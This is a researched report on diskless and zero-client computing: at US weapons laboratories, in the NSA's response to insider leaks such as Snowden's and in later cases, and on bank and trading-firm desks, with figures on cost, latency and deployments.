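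Putting a terminal on every desk would probably not have prevented this theft, since the open ports were on the computers in the vault. Rack locks or a second person watching anyone who opened a rack might have prevented it. Terminals also don't protect paper documents or stop people from bringing in their own computers. In the same year, someone took an unauthorized laptop with a wireless connection into a restricted area at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, according to Route Fifty's *DOE IG reviews security at Oak Ridge* (2008).

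Friedman said one of the most disturbing aspects of the case was how it came to light. Police found the material by chance during an investigation unrelated to the laboratory, and he said the loss might otherwise never have been discovered. Because Los Alamos had no reliable way to detect thefts, it is hard to judge the diskless program by comparing the number of known thefts before and after it.

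### What the laboratories put on the desks

The cheapest method was to keep the existing PCs and run them without disks. Y-12 had classified workstations in rooms that were not vaults. The rules did not allow fixed writable disks there, so many of the machines had removable hard drives that staff had to track and lock away. The plant worked with a software company, Venturcom, on a product that lets an ordinary PC run diskless. Energy Daily's *Venturcom Will Protect Data At DOE Nuclear Complex* (2004), which reprints the company's announcement, says that Y-12 needed no additional hardware. The company told Nextgov that a license cost $200 to $600 per workstation.

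Los Alamos's Applied Physics Division, which studies the design and performance of nuclear weapons, decided that the diskless PCs on its classified network were not safe enough. *Classified Medialess Computing in the Applied Physics Division* (Douglas, 2008) explained why. The department's official threat model covered outside attackers and careless employees. Ahmad Douglas and three colleagues, who did most of the work, added malicious employees with top clearances and malicious system administrators. A malicious employee could start a diskless PC from a CD, attach a disk to it, or plug another device into the classified network port in the office wall. Staff had been going from office to office to seal ports with epoxy and disable them in software.

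The team compared seven options and immediately ruled out the ordinary PC with a disk. Two of the options in the table below use KVM (keyboard, video and mouse). A KVM extender leaves the whole computer in a server room and lengthens its connection to the screen, keyboard and mouse.

| Option | On the user's desk | The division's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Diskless PC | A full computer without a disk | Rejected as too risky |
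| Analog KVM | A bulky receiver on dedicated fiber | Excellent security and full performance, but about $10,000 per pair of units, three pairs of fibers for each user and a limit of 1,000 meters |
| Digital KVM | A receiver on the ordinary network | Rejected: one computer per user to maintain, no support for some operating systems, resolution too low |
| Commercial Linux terminals | A terminal served by a shared machine | Rejected: unencrypted, and as easy to attack as a diskless PC |
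| Custom Linux terminals | The same, with the division's own software | Workable after extensive development |
| Sun Ray | A terminal of about $500 that draws 8 watts | Chosen, despite weak 3D graphics and no good answer for Mac users |

The division then had Los Alamos security analysts attack the Sun Ray. They judged the hardware solid but found an exploitable flaw in the server software, which Sun patched within two weeks. They also found that an attacker could defeat the setting that blocks USB storage, and that this was trivial with administrator rights. The division planned to enforce the block independently with a firewall between the offices and the servers, but in 2008 the firewall was still about a year away.

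Douglas's plan treated every office as insecure and concentrated the risk in the server room, where heavy locked racks would stand inside a vault and opening a rack would require two people. He did not mention the 2006 theft, but his plan addressed the weakness it had exposed. He expected that, once the system was finished, a thief could copy data no faster than by filming the screen.

The laboratory's weapons engineers chose KVM. *Medialess Computing* (2008), by their computer support manager, Brian Martinez, describes the arrangement. His team had installed 900 units for 1,566 users of classified systems, so many people presumably shared a unit. Every desktop and workstation had become diskless by the department's definition, and only machine-tool controllers kept a disk.

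Here, "diskless" meant only that there was no hard drive at the desk. Each user's computer still had one, 80 gigabytes in one model, but the drive was in the vault. The unit on the desk recognized only keyboards, mice and similar devices. The team also disabled USB storage on the computers, both in software and with a hardware setting on the motherboard. The vault in the 2006 case lacked these controls.

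### Why one product did not suit everyone

"Currently one size does not fit all," Martinez said. His team used or offered four technologies, largely because of vault space. Engineers who needed high-end graphics each got a full workstation on its own fiber link, and a rack held 16 of these. Other users could work on ClearCube blades, which are PCs built as thin cards, and a rack held 80. Housing all 900 units would have taken 57 racks for high-end workstations or 12 for blades.

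Physicists wanted two 2560 by 1600 pixel screens and fast 3D graphics, but the Sun Ray's processor could not decrypt and decompress images quickly enough, so moving pictures tore. Sun worked on a faster model, and the division bought four graphics servers to draw the images centrally in the meantime. Mac users had no settled solution, and the fallback was to give them KVM while pressing them to switch. Managers and support staff mainly needed calendars and office software.

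Some work still required disks. Applied Physics had to read media from collaborators at other sites, send them data, move files between machines at different classification levels, and copy important data off the disks it was retiring. Los Alamos moved much of this work into what it called a super vault-type room, where security professionals ran the storage, printing, scanning and mailing. GAO reported that the room held 65% of the accountable media by early 2008.

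### Deadline, exemptions and cost

The department and NNSA eventually set a deadline of September 30, 2008, the end of the fiscal year and some months before Abraham's five years were up. In March 2008, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Diskless Conversion Project helping Lab manage information security risk* reported that the laboratory had beaten its 2007 target and was on course for the deadline. The project's head, Charlotte Lindsey, said the project initially had no additional funding. Its security staff also had to meet a compliance order the energy secretary issued after the 2006 theft.

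When Los Alamos received a request for an exemption, reviewers asked whether the laboratory could eliminate the workstation or move people elsewhere to do the job. If it could not, they asked whether the need justified the expense and whether the exemption had to be permanent. The laboratory did not say how many requests it received or approved.

GTSI, a contractor that integrated equipment from 15 vendors for NNSA, claimed in a 2009 case study that the agency's diskless project finished on time and within budget. The company had an interest in saying so, but Martinez's figures support the claim for weapons engineering. For Applied Physics, the claim depends on whether meeting the mandate was enough, since the division's old diskless PCs would arguably have met it even though the division considered them unsafe.

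Neither Los Alamos nor GTSI published a total cost, but the earlier estimates can be checked against the Applied Physics budget. The division committed $2.0 million for about 400 people, or $5,000 each, which Douglas compared to the price of one high-end workstation per person. This paid for 600 terminals, more than 100 servers, a new network, software licenses, secure racks and months of help from engineers. At $5,000 per person, the $10 million to $15 million proposed in 2000 would have covered 2,000 to 3,000 people. Applied Physics and weapons engineering at Los Alamos together had nearly 2,000, so the estimate looks too low for the whole weapons complex.

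In 2004 the claimed cost for Los Alamos alone was $30 million to $40 million, which Brian called a familiar exaggeration by officials who did not want to do the work. Based on the Applied Physics figures, that sum would have covered 6,000 to 8,000 people at a laboratory with about 13,000 employees, so the claim was not outlandish. Software like Y-12's would have cost far less but left a full PC on the desk.

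Douglas also estimated that replacing 800 classified PCs would save about $125,000 a year in electricity. His calculation counts the new servers' power use only during a ten-hour working day, although he promised scientists overnight computing on them. If the servers ran around the clock all year, the saving would be closer to $70,000, based on his other figures.

GAO's 2008 review is the closest thing to an outside assessment of the result. Los Alamos officials told GAO that moving information from disks to the classified network replaced a physical security risk with a cyber security risk. A senior official said that good network protection kept the new risk small. GAO did not test this because it was examining the department's cyber security in a separate study. GAO doubted that the wider security improvements would last, because the laboratory's plan for meeting the compliance order ended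 in December 2008.

### After the first equipment

Martinez's presentation carries a 2008 document number, but some of the hardware in it came out around 2010. His team was using a ClearCube fiber terminal at the time, and he listed a newer ClearCube fiber zero client as its future replacement. The zero client had a built-in smart-card reader and could show virtual desktops, so a user would no longer need a dedicated computer in the vault.

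It is uncertain whether Los Alamos made that change. Martinez and GTSI describe the program around 2010, so their accounts don't show what the weapons laboratories use today. By then, many of the computers had been moved into vaults, and the laboratories had spent years on the fiber, racks and procedures that went with them. Putting disks back on the desks would have meant tracking them all again, so a return to the old arrangement seems unlikely, though this is an inference.

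## How have secrets still left classified networks?

Removing disks from desks is meant to stop thefts like Chelsea Manning's. In 2010 Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, worked at an ordinary computer that was connected to SIPRNet and could write to discs. She copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables, carried the discs out and gave the files to WikiLeaks, which published them. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in 2013, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

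Manning (2013), in *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, told the court that she had enjoyed the challenge of reviewing large amounts of information from various sources. The Army trains analysts to do this, so her job explained why she was reading so much. With a terminal that had no disc drive and blocked USB ports, she could still have read the same files but would have had no quick way to take them, and hundreds of thousands of documents were too many to copy by hand.

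Edward Snowden's theft from NSA is harder to interpret, because the agency was installing thin clients at the time.

### The thin-on-thick machine in Hawaii

The fullest official account of Snowden's leak is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which the government later released with large parts blacked out. The committee's staff worked on it for two years and visited both of Snowden's workplaces in Hawaii. To avoid disrupting a possible trial, they did not interview Snowden or his co-workers. They relied instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. Snowden went to Russia and has not stood trial, so no court has tested the account.

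Snowden moved to Hawaii in March 2012 as a systems administrator for Dell, an NSA contractor. Most of the NSA staff there had just moved into a new building, but he and other support workers stayed in "the tunnel", an underground plant from the Second World War. His job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers.

Many of the files Snowden later leaked were in a shared area of NSA's intranet, officials told NPR (WGCU, *Officials*, 2013). Anyone cleared for Top Secret intelligence could read them. NSA gave them that access because intelligence agencies had failed to share what they knew before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Snowden's job included moving especially sensitive documents from the shared area to a safer place, so colleagues who saw him moving documents had no reason to object.

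According to the House Intelligence Committee, Edward Snowden began mass downloading on July 12, 2012. He used wget and DownThemAll, ordinary tools for downloading many files over slow connections, which administrators had on the classified networks for legitimate work. He gave the tools lists of web addresses and wrote short scripts to download sequentially numbered pages. He also used his administrator's rights to search other employees' personal network drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their credentials. One of those colleagues later lost a security clearance and resigned.

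Snowden first collected the files on his own network drive. Another administrator noticed that the drive was unusually full and asked why, and Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. At that point his large collection of documents was still on NSA's servers.

In late August 2012 Snowden asked for a thin-on-thick machine, an ordinary PC that displays a virtual desktop. NSA Hawaii was then halfway through replacing thick clients with thin clients. It had recently bought many desktop PCs, and using them to display virtual desktops gave it uniform security policies and easier information sharing without the cost of new terminals. These machines were already so common there that Snowden's request needed no special approval.

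The committee says this setup "opened up a loophole for Snowden to exploit". The method is redacted. According to the unredacted text, NSA logged everything users did on thick clients connected to the network, Snowden knew this, and he took files off the network to put them on removable media later. In general, policies for a virtual desktop do not automatically apply to the physical PC used to access it, including its disk and ports. Snowden's job involved large transfers, so NSA's monitoring did not flag them. The committee found no evidence that NSA knew about the weakness.

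The best evidence that the machine mattered is that Snowden had to go back to it after he changed jobs. In late March 2013 he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst at a different NSA site, where he could access more documents. His new desk had no thin-on-thick workstation, so to take files out he had to drive twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours. The committee says he had no other reason to go there.

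The equipment at his new desk stopped him from removing files there, at least by his usual method, but he continued the theft from his old workstation, which he could still use even though his new job didn't require it. NSA could have prevented those later trips by withdrawing his access to the old workstation when he changed jobs, even if it had kept every thin-on-thick PC in the building.

The committee named three relatively simple changes that would have greatly reduced what he took or stopped him altogether:

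- automatic detection of misuse of tools like wget
- physically disabling removable media on the workstations of staff who had no work reason to use it
- requiring two people for any transfer of data to removable media

None of these requires a thin client. The second might not have covered Snowden, because a systems administrator whose job includes moving files may well have a work reason, or be able to claim one. The two-person rule is the strongest of the three, since it doesn't depend on deciding in advance who is trustworthy.

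### Did thin clients make the theft easier?

In August 2013, three years before the committee reported, NBC News gave nearly the opposite explanation. It reported that Snowden needed only a few thumb drives and a willingness to exploit "a gaping hole in an antiquated security system" (quoted in beSpacific's *NBC Reports*). Richard Esposito and Matthew Cole, relying on unnamed intelligence sources, wrote that a thin client in Hawaii gave Snowden direct access to servers at NSA headquarters in Maryland, 5,000 miles away.

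emptywheel's *As with Manning Leak, Snowden Leak Reveals DOD Doesn't Protect Security* (2013) quotes more of the NBC story, which explains why the thin client helped Snowden in particular. As an administrator he could open any file he wanted, and hardly anyone audited what he did. "At certain levels, you are the audit," one official said. Another source said he could have posed as any other user of NSA's intranet.

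Most of that describes an administrator's privileges. An ordinary user on the same terminal could open only the file types their profile allowed. l33tdawg (2013) made this objection at once in *How Snowden got the NSA documents*, calling the thin client a red herring and noting that NBC had not named the product. Help Net Security's *How did Snowden steal the NSA documents and cover his tracks?* emphasized the other half of NBC's account, the elevated privileges that let Snowden open files and alter the logs.

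The two accounts also conflict on facts:

| | NBC's sources, August 2013 | House Intelligence Committee, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| When he took the files | While employed by Booz Allen | From July 2012, when he worked for Dell, and again while at Booz Allen |
| Machine | A thin client | A thin-on-thick PC |
| How much he took | 20,000 documents | 1.5 million documents |
| Traces left | None | Enough for NSA to reconstruct his methods |

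The committee's account of the machine deserves more weight than NBC's, because the committee had NSA's written answers about the computer at his desk, while NBC's sources were speaking within three months of the first leak. NBC's sources may also have used "thin client" loosely, since a thin-on-thick PC looks like a thin client when in use.

NBC had a point about the servers, since central storage puts more files within one administrator's reach. The time difference also helped, because an administrator in Hawaii could work on the Maryland servers after most people in Maryland had gone home. Snowden used his privileges to collect the documents from the central servers, then used the PC on his desk to take them away.

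### Gellman's criticism of the committee

Barton Gellman, one of the four journalists who received NSA documents from Snowden, criticized the committee's findings in an article for The Century Foundation, a research organization. He called the work "aggressively dishonest" on first reading, but later decided that description was too kind.

Gellman disputed several of the committee's claims about Snowden. The committee said Snowden left Army training because of shin splints, but Gellman had seen Army paperwork that gave the diagnosis as stress fractures in both legs. The committee also said Snowden never earned a high school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen the state's record, which showed a score of 3550 on a test with a pass mark of 2250. Gellman also defended Snowden's account of his CIA job and of a change to his performance review there, and doubted that Snowden, an experienced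 engineer, needed to steal the answers to an entry-level test.

The committee qualifies two of these points in footnotes to the full review. It acknowledges that one of Snowden's associates claims to have seen the diploma record, and that untreated shin splints can turn into stress fractures.

Gellman's criticisms do not concern the thin-on-thick passage. He was responding to the committee's three-page executive summary, which did not mention Snowden's workstation, while the full review was still classified. The mistakes he found are a reason to doubt the committee on Snowden's character and honesty, about which its members had strong views. Its account of the workstation mostly repeats what NSA told it. NSA is still the only source, but the account is unlikely to be invented because it embarrassed NSA.

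One of Gellman's objections does affect the estimate of how much Snowden took through the loophole. He pointed out that senior intelligence officials had said they could only estimate the number of documents. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said officials assumed Snowden took everything he could reach, and Keith Alexander, then director of NSA, said the agency could count only what Snowden "touched" or "may have downloaded". The figure of 1.5 million is therefore better read as an upper estimate than as a count of the documents he took.

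### Secure the Net

In June 2013 the NSA began Secure the Net, a program that grew to 40 measures for controlling its computers, data and staff. That September the agency's chief technology officer, Lonny Anderson, told NPR that nobody could now do what Snowden did. He said some NSA computers had still had working USB ports in June, but the agency had since locked these down "hard" and put them in areas where two people had to be present. He also promised to tag sensitive documents so that only people who needed them could open them, and to let no administrator work alone.

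Joel Brenner, a former NSA inspector general, warned in the same report that an agency also has to get information quickly to the people who need it, and that it cannot pursue either aim without the other.

Congress later asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check the work. The resulting report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), covers the seven of the 40 measures that the auditors considered most important for controlling privileged users, who have more access than ordinary work requires. The auditors visited NSA's headquarters and its sites in Texas, Utah and North Carolina between January and July 2016.

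| Measure | Result | What remained to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new model for system administration | Done | Nothing: NSA now sorts administrators into tiers by level of access |
| Count the system administrators | Done | Nothing |
| Require two people to enter data centers and machine rooms | Partly done | No guidance on managing keys; unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Require two-stage login for administrators | Partly done | Some high-risk administrators not covered |
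| Monitor privileged users with software | Not done effectively | Monitoring did not cover everything these users did |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively | The number rose |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not done effectively | The number rose |

Data transfer agents are the staff whom NSA authorizes to move data to and from its systems on removable media. They matter most at a site that is removing ports from its desks, because they can still copy data after most staff lose their ports. If their number keeps growing, the site is adding people who can copy data despite the restriction.

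NSA could not say how many transfer agents it had in 2013. Staff kept the list by hand, and it became corrupted in the months before Snowden's leaks. They also tracked privileged users by hand, in a spreadsheet that NSA told the auditors it no longer had. Between July and September 2013 NSA withdrew privileges from some, but not all, of these users and made them reapply. In early 2014 it made everyone who wanted to be a transfer agent apply. According to the Defense Department Inspector General, NSA then compared the number of applications with its earlier estimate of agents, which it had no records to support, reported the difference as a reduction, and declared the measure complete. The number of approved agents grew steadily over the following year.

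*NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, a 2017 blog post by the security specialist Schneier, quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler on the missing lists. Wheeler suggested that either someone at NSA lost or withheld the records, or an adversary destroyed them to hide who else had Snowden's kind of access. There is no public evidence for the second explanation, and badly kept spreadsheets are common. Schneier had assumed that NSA did more about insider security after Snowden.

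The unlocked racks are a more basic problem, which Los Alamos also had in 2006. Ten years later, auditors found unlocked racks in rooms full of classified servers at three NSA sites. NSA had told Congress in June 2015 that it had finished 34 of the 40 measures, and the House committee counted four still outstanding in August 2016. Some of the measures counted as finished were incomplete.

NSA accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed some of their criticism. It said that it had moved urgently after a serious breach, that no single measure can remove the danger from insiders, and that its measures together had greatly reduced the risk. It called its progress "a good news story". The auditors replied that urgency did not excuse the lack of a plan. Making some users justify their privileges again was a sensible emergency step, but without reliable earlier figures NSA could not show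 that it had reduced the number of privileged users.

A second audit, the Defense Department Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), covered a successor program called Secure the Enterprise. Most of its findings are redacted, but several recommendations are readable. The auditors told NSA to identify all the desktop computers connected to its network, find a way to monitor those on which it was not recording user activity, and regularly test that the monitoring worked. They also wanted an automated way to find every connected device. As of December 2017, the auditors had closed none of their recommendations and listed the one about desktops as unresolved.

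This is probably the most useful part of the record for anyone planning to replace PCs with terminals, because an organization without a full list of its desktop machines cannot know whether it has replaced them all, or which ones are thin-on-thick. The numbers are redacted, so it is unclear whether NSA's list was missing a handful of machines or thousands.

The second audit also found that NSA did fewer random inspections at its entrances after it started the new program. Such inspections are one of the few measures that can catch someone leaving with paper documents. The auditors wanted continuous inspections at the riskiest locations. NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, accepted that the agency had failed "to adequately establish a physical inspections regime". He expected the improvements to be complete by the third quarter of fiscal year 2018.

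### Paper, photographs and notepads

Three more recent cases involved little or no copying at a computer. The government's public accounts describe what the accused read, printed or wrote down, but not the type of terminal they used.

Jack Teixeira, who worked in computer support for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, could read Top Secret intelligence on JWICS. According to the FBI's 2023 affidavit, he began by typing out classified text for friends on Discord, a chat service, then took documents home to photograph because he worried that someone at work would catch him transcribing. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had seen him taking notes on intelligence he had no need for and had not reported it properly. The inspector general also found that his unit had no controls to monitor print jobs, so someone on the night shift could print many documents unnoticed.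 Teixeira pleaded guilty to six federal counts in March 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison that November.

In October 2024, CIA analyst Asif Rahman printed two Top Secret documents about a US ally's plans to attack an adversary. The press identified the countries as Israel and Iran. Rahman admitted in his plea that he took the pages home, photographed them, altered the images to hide their source, and sent them to people not authorized to see them. The documents appeared on social media the next day. He pleaded guilty in January 2025 and was sentenced to 37 months that June.

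The simplest method was copying by hand. In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency division that looks for insider threats, and alleged that he had offered secrets to a friendly foreign government. According to the FBI, he copied classified information onto a notepad at his desk over about three days and carried the notes out. He then allegedly left a thumb drive of typed documents in a park for someone he believed was a foreign official but who was working for the FBI. No court had ruled on these allegations when he was arrested.

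Laatsch's case is a fair test of what terminals can prevent, because his agency had planned twenty years earlier to put Sun Ray terminals on most analysts' desks. Whether he had one is not public. If the FBI is right, it would have made no difference, because he took the secrets out of the building on paper and used the thumb drive only afterwards. Blocking every USB port in the agency would not have stopped him either.

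Printing is easier to control than handwriting. Blocking a terminal's USB ports does not stop printing, because staff in most offices print over the network from the remote computer. To prevent another leak like Rahman's, a site has to decide who may print, record each job, and check bags at the door. Moving the desktops to a central server helps, because an administrator can then set everyone's printing rules in one place.

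Handwriting and photographs are harder to stop. Secure rooms already ban phones, and Teixeira and Rahman photographed their documents at home, which suggests the ban had some effect. To counter handwritten notes, an agency can limit what each person may open and watch for people reading material unrelated to their jobs. Teixeira's supervisors had noticed both his note-taking and the questions he asked.

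These routes are slow, which limits the damage. A Defense Intelligence Agency official told the House committee that Snowden's 1.5 million documents, if printed, would make a stack more than three miles high. Even the 20,000 in NBC's account would have been hard to carry out in a bag without many trips. But Rahman's two documents were enough to reveal a military plan.

| Case | Route out | Would a terminal without ports have closed it? |
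|---|---|---|
| Manning, 2010 | Files copied to disc at an ordinary computer | Yes, for bulk copying; she could still have taken notes |
| Snowden, 2012–13 | Files collected with administrator's rights, then taken out through a thin-on-thick PC | Probably at his own desk; less certainly overall, because an administrator might have found another machine with working ports |
| Teixeira, 2022–23 | Text typed out, then paper documents taken home and photographed | No; print controls and earlier reports by supervisors might have |
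| Rahman, 2024 | Printed pages taken home and photographed | No; print controls or a bag search might have |
| Laatsch, 2025 (as alleged) | Handwritten notes carried out, then typed up | No |

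## How do banks and trading firms use zero clients?

Banks and trading firms were moving computers off traders' desks in the same years that the Defense Intelligence Agency was installing Sun Rays. Cisco's 2008 design guide *Trading Floor Architecture* describes trading desks that hold only a keyboard-and-screen extender or a very thin terminal such as the Sun Ray, while the computers run in a data center. The firms' reasons were mostly different from the government's. They wanted cooler rooms, easier desk moves and quick recovery when a machine failed, and protecting data was often a lower priority.

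Most of the public evidence comes from companies that sell the equipment. It covers traders' needs and the products' functions fairly well, but it is weak on how many firms use the products and how much those firms saved. A few of the sellers' claims can be checked against the trade press.

### What a trader's desk needs

Traders commonly use four or more 4K displays to show live charts, streaming prices and video, according to Brett and O'Dowd's *The Modern Trader Desktop* (2026), an article for the server software company Nutanix. *Digital Transformation in the Financial Services Industry* (2021), a brochure from the graphics processor maker NVIDIA, says that some traders work at small desks with up to 15 programs open at a time. In 2008 Cisco often found three or more workstations at one desk.

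The most important program is usually the Bloomberg Terminal, which, despite its name, is subscription software for prices, news, analysis and trading. According to Brett and O'Dowd, it has more than 350,000 subscribers, who each pay roughly $32,000 a year. Bloomberg's guidelines specify 12 virtual processors and 32 gigabytes of memory per desktop, far more than email and word processing need. Traders also build large models in Excel, and they quickly notice a lagging mouse or a late keystroke.

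Many financial staff also use unusual devices, such as a special Bloomberg keyboard. HP's *Embrace flexible remote access that's fully data security compliant*, a 2023 brochure for financial firms, advertises support for this keyboard. In *Ignis Asset Management*, a customer story from the terminal maker 10ZiG, staff at the British fund manager say their keyboards needed software on both the thin client and the virtual desktop. The firm also had to support dictation devices and a label printer. Poor support for such equipment can make a project fail. According to 10ZiG's *UK Wealth Management achieves streamlined endpoint management*, another British firm tried two dozen thin clients from an earlier supplier, but they did not support its smart-card readers and dictation software.

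A zero client makes this easier by passing the device through to the remote computer, so only the remote computer needs the software. But a trading firm then can't block every USB device except ordinary keyboards and mice, as the Los Alamos weapons engineers did. It has to maintain a list of which devices to allow.

### Where a delay costs money

Moving a trader's computer to another room adds a delay, because the screen image has to travel to the desk and each click has to travel back. Trading firms accept the delay because the orders that depend most on speed never pass through the terminal.

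In Cisco's design, automated trading programs run in the firm's data center or on machines at the exchange, close to the incoming prices. Cisco says such trading needs delays below 5 milliseconds. Human traders watch from elsewhere. When a trader clicks to buy, the terminal sends the click to a remote computer, which sends the order. The terminal's delay therefore affects only what the trader sees and how soon a click arrives, and people take roughly 200 milliseconds to react to a change on a screen.

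In a 2008 guide, Cisco recommended a network round trip of less than 20 milliseconds between terminal and computer for a responsive desktop, and warned of a slight lag between 20 and 40. Networks within a campus typically took less than one millisecond, so a server room in the same building easily meets the target. A trader with four displays needs 2 to 3 megabits per second, and streaming video needs about 9. Cisco also estimated that a firm could save 150 to 500 milliseconds, at least seven times the 20-millisecond limit for the terminal, by taking prices directly from an exchange instead of through a data company.

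Sellers often blur this distinction. HP's brochure opens with the claim that microseconds can be worth millions, and NVIDIA's cites a loss of $4 million per millisecond for brokers whose electronic trading platforms run 5 milliseconds behind. Both figures make sense for automated trading, where no one is looking at a screen, but neither is a reason to choose one terminal over another.

Cisco's 20 milliseconds is a design target, and independent measurements from working trading floors would be better evidence. Brett and O'Dowd monitored delay in their tests but report no figure in milliseconds. Cisco does show that a simple test can understate delay. On one real network, a test that sent one small packet each second put the one-way delay below about 5 milliseconds nearly all the time, while timing the actual application traffic showed a delay of around 20 milliseconds, with bursts far higher.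 Cisco was promoting its own measuring product, but a firm can check the result by timing its own traffic during a busy trading hour.

### Sharing a server or having a whole computer

The terminal on the desk can be the same whichever kind of computer is at the other end. Firms choose among three arrangements:

| | Shared virtual desktop | Virtual desktop with graphics hardware | One remote workstation per trader |
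|---|---|---|---|
| What each user gets | Part of a server's processor and memory | The same, plus part of a graphics processor (GPU) | A whole computer, with its own processor and GPU |
| Screens | Enough for office work; slow with heavy graphics | Two 4K or four HD in NVIDIA's basic version, up to two 8K in its workstation version | Four to six 4K in one current product |
| Main weakness | Lag when scrolling or drawing charts | Other users on the same server can slow it down | One machine for every trader, idle when that trader is |
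| Typical user | Office staff | Analysts, advisers and some traders | Traders and quantitative analysts |

The main reason to give each trader a whole computer is to avoid slowdowns when the market is busiest. ClearCube's *Centralized Workstation for Trading Floor* warns of "noisy neighbor" effects, in which one user's heavy work slows down everyone else on the same graphics processor. Sharing works well in an ordinary office because people are busy at different times, but a sudden price move probably makes all the traders redraw charts and recalculate spreadsheets at once.

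ClearCube sells dedicated machines, so it has a reason to stress this. NVIDIA, which sells software for sharing GPUs, promises consistent performance with a guaranteed quality of service. Brett and O'Dowd's laboratory test gives sharing some support. Bloomberg's own diagnostic tool gave the virtual desktops 7.4 out of 10 whether 32 or 256 people were logged in, and logging in took about seven seconds throughout. But the testers added a server for every 32 users, so no server got more crowded as the total grew. The test therefore shows that a firm can add traders by adding servers, but not whether one trader's enormous calculation would slow down the other 31 on the same server. The article also gives no score for an ordinary PC to compare with the 7.4.

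Sharing servers costs less than giving each trader a dedicated computer. Brett and O'Dowd project that 16 servers could hold 480 trader desktops, even if one server failed, while dedicated machines would require 480 computers. But the price of a separate computer may not matter much to a firm that already pays $32,000 a year for one program on each desk. ClearCube also points out that with dedicated computers the firm keeps its existing hardware, drivers and programs, which spares IT staff a conversion project.

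Suppliers differ in how they divide hardware among users. Dell Technologies' design for financial firms gives each trader a share of a GPU. HPE sells small blades that give each user a separate processor, GPU and storage. ClearCube suggests combining the two approaches, with one connection broker that sends traders to their own workstations and administrative staff to virtual desktops on a shared server. That combination fits both groups' needs well, but suppliers' catalogs show only what firms can buy, not how many traders have a computer to themselves.

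### Who has installed them

An NVIDIA customer story describes a retail bank that first gave virtual desktops with shared GPUs to general employees, who used several high-resolution screens. The bank rolled out Windows 10 without complaints about performance. Its creative department worked on brochures in Photoshop while the files stayed in the data center, which reduced the risk of leaks before publication. This success led other parts of the firm to consider the system, and the trading floor became the second phase. Starting with office staff made sense because a frozen desktop does much less harm in the brochure department than on a trading desk.

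The best documented deployment in finance is at Ignis, which managed £67.6 billion in September 2013. It had already moved its desktops to servers, but staff reached them through HP thin clients that ran their own version of Windows. Staff had to change their password on the thin client for it to work on the server. Ignis tested terminals from several makers and replaced the thin clients with about 200 zero clients from 10ZiG, with more planned. The time to reach the desktop fell from two and a half minutes to under one, though part of that gain came from a separate change to where Windows kept users' folders.

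NVIDIA describes two trading firms without naming them. The first, a multinational in the northeastern United States, had 300 traders on thin clients who complained of slow performance. *Hybrid Work Solutions for Financial Services* reports that the firm fixed this with NVIDIA's basic office version of GPU sharing, which NVIDIA doesn't normally recommend for traders. The firm fitted more users on each server and met its cost target. The second, a New York hedge fund, could not get adequate speed or screen resolution from virtual desktops until it added GPUs. It now uses the workstation version of NVIDIA's GPU sharing for more than 50 traders.

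Less detail is available about smaller examples. The South African technology site IT-Online reports that the Indian broker Kotak Securities uses thin clients. 10ZiG reports that First National Bank of Hutchinson, in the United States, adopted 10ZiG zero clients.

| Firm | Date | Size | What the staff use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignis Asset Management | About 2013 | About 200 terminals | Zero clients and virtual desktops | 10ZiG |
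| US multinational, unnamed | By 2021 | 300 traders | Thin clients and virtual desktops with shared GPUs | NVIDIA |
| New York hedge fund, unnamed | By 2021 | More than 50 traders | Virtual workstations with shared GPUs | NVIDIA |
| Redbrick Associates, back-office services | By 2023 | Not given | Zero clients and virtual desktops in Amazon's cloud | HP |
| QuantumRoot, trading software | By 2023 | Not given | Two remote workstations for each developer | HP |

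All the reported sizes of zero client deployments at banks and trading firms come from sellers, and the largest is 300 people. By comparison, the Army planned to put zero clients on about 14,400 desks at the Pentagon alone. Large banks may well have installed thousands without announcing it, since a bank gains little from publishing how its trading floor works.

### Why the firms wanted them

The simplest reason for trading firms to use zero clients is heat. Several powerful PCs under each desk make a trading floor hot and noisy, and ClearCube advertises cooler, quieter rooms as a benefit. HP claims that zero clients have cut trading-floor cooling costs by as much as half in some deployments, but it doesn't name those deployments. The workstations still give off heat in the data center, so a firm's total saving depends on how cheaply it can cool that room.

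Desk moves come up even more often. Banks regularly reseat traders beside the people they work with, such as the equity or commodities team. If the traders use ordinary PCs, a technician has to move the machines. Tony Hilliard, chief commercial officer of the workstation company Amulet Hotkey, says that letting traders log in to the same workstation from any authorized device significantly lowers the cost of these moves. A trader can sit down at another terminal and keep working, much as a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst could with a smart card.

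Firms also want to recover quickly from failures. When a terminal breaks, someone can plug in a spare, which took about two minutes at Ignis. A reviewer in eWeek's *VDI Vies to Host Client Workloads* estimated that keeping old machines as spares could cut an outage from many hours or a day to an hour or two. When the remote computer fails, Cisco's design lets IT staff assign the trader another one, in another data center if necessary. Firms had worried about losing a whole site since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the New York hedge fund wanted remote access after Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of the city in 2012. However, a fault in the shared servers can stop every trader at once.

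Lower support costs are the most disputed benefit. Ignis wanted fewer desktops to maintain, and HP and ClearCube both promise savings. Intel's *VDI TCO Analysis for Office Worker Environments*, based on six months of surveys, vendor research and tests, found that virtual desktops saved money on hardware but cost more overall than well-managed PCs because of higher software and engineering costs. Intel sells PC processors and studied office workers, so its result may not hold for a trader with three workstations. A manager at First National Bank of Hutchinson was pleased with his zero clients but said the IT department's job had become more complex because of the knowledge virtual desktops require.

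ClearCube says most financial institutions recover the cost within two to three years, but it shows no calculation. NVIDIA advertises shared graphics for as little as $2 per user per month. That price covers only NVIDIA's software and graphics cards, divided among 87 users of shared applications. A bank would also have to pay for servers, terminals and the staff to run them.

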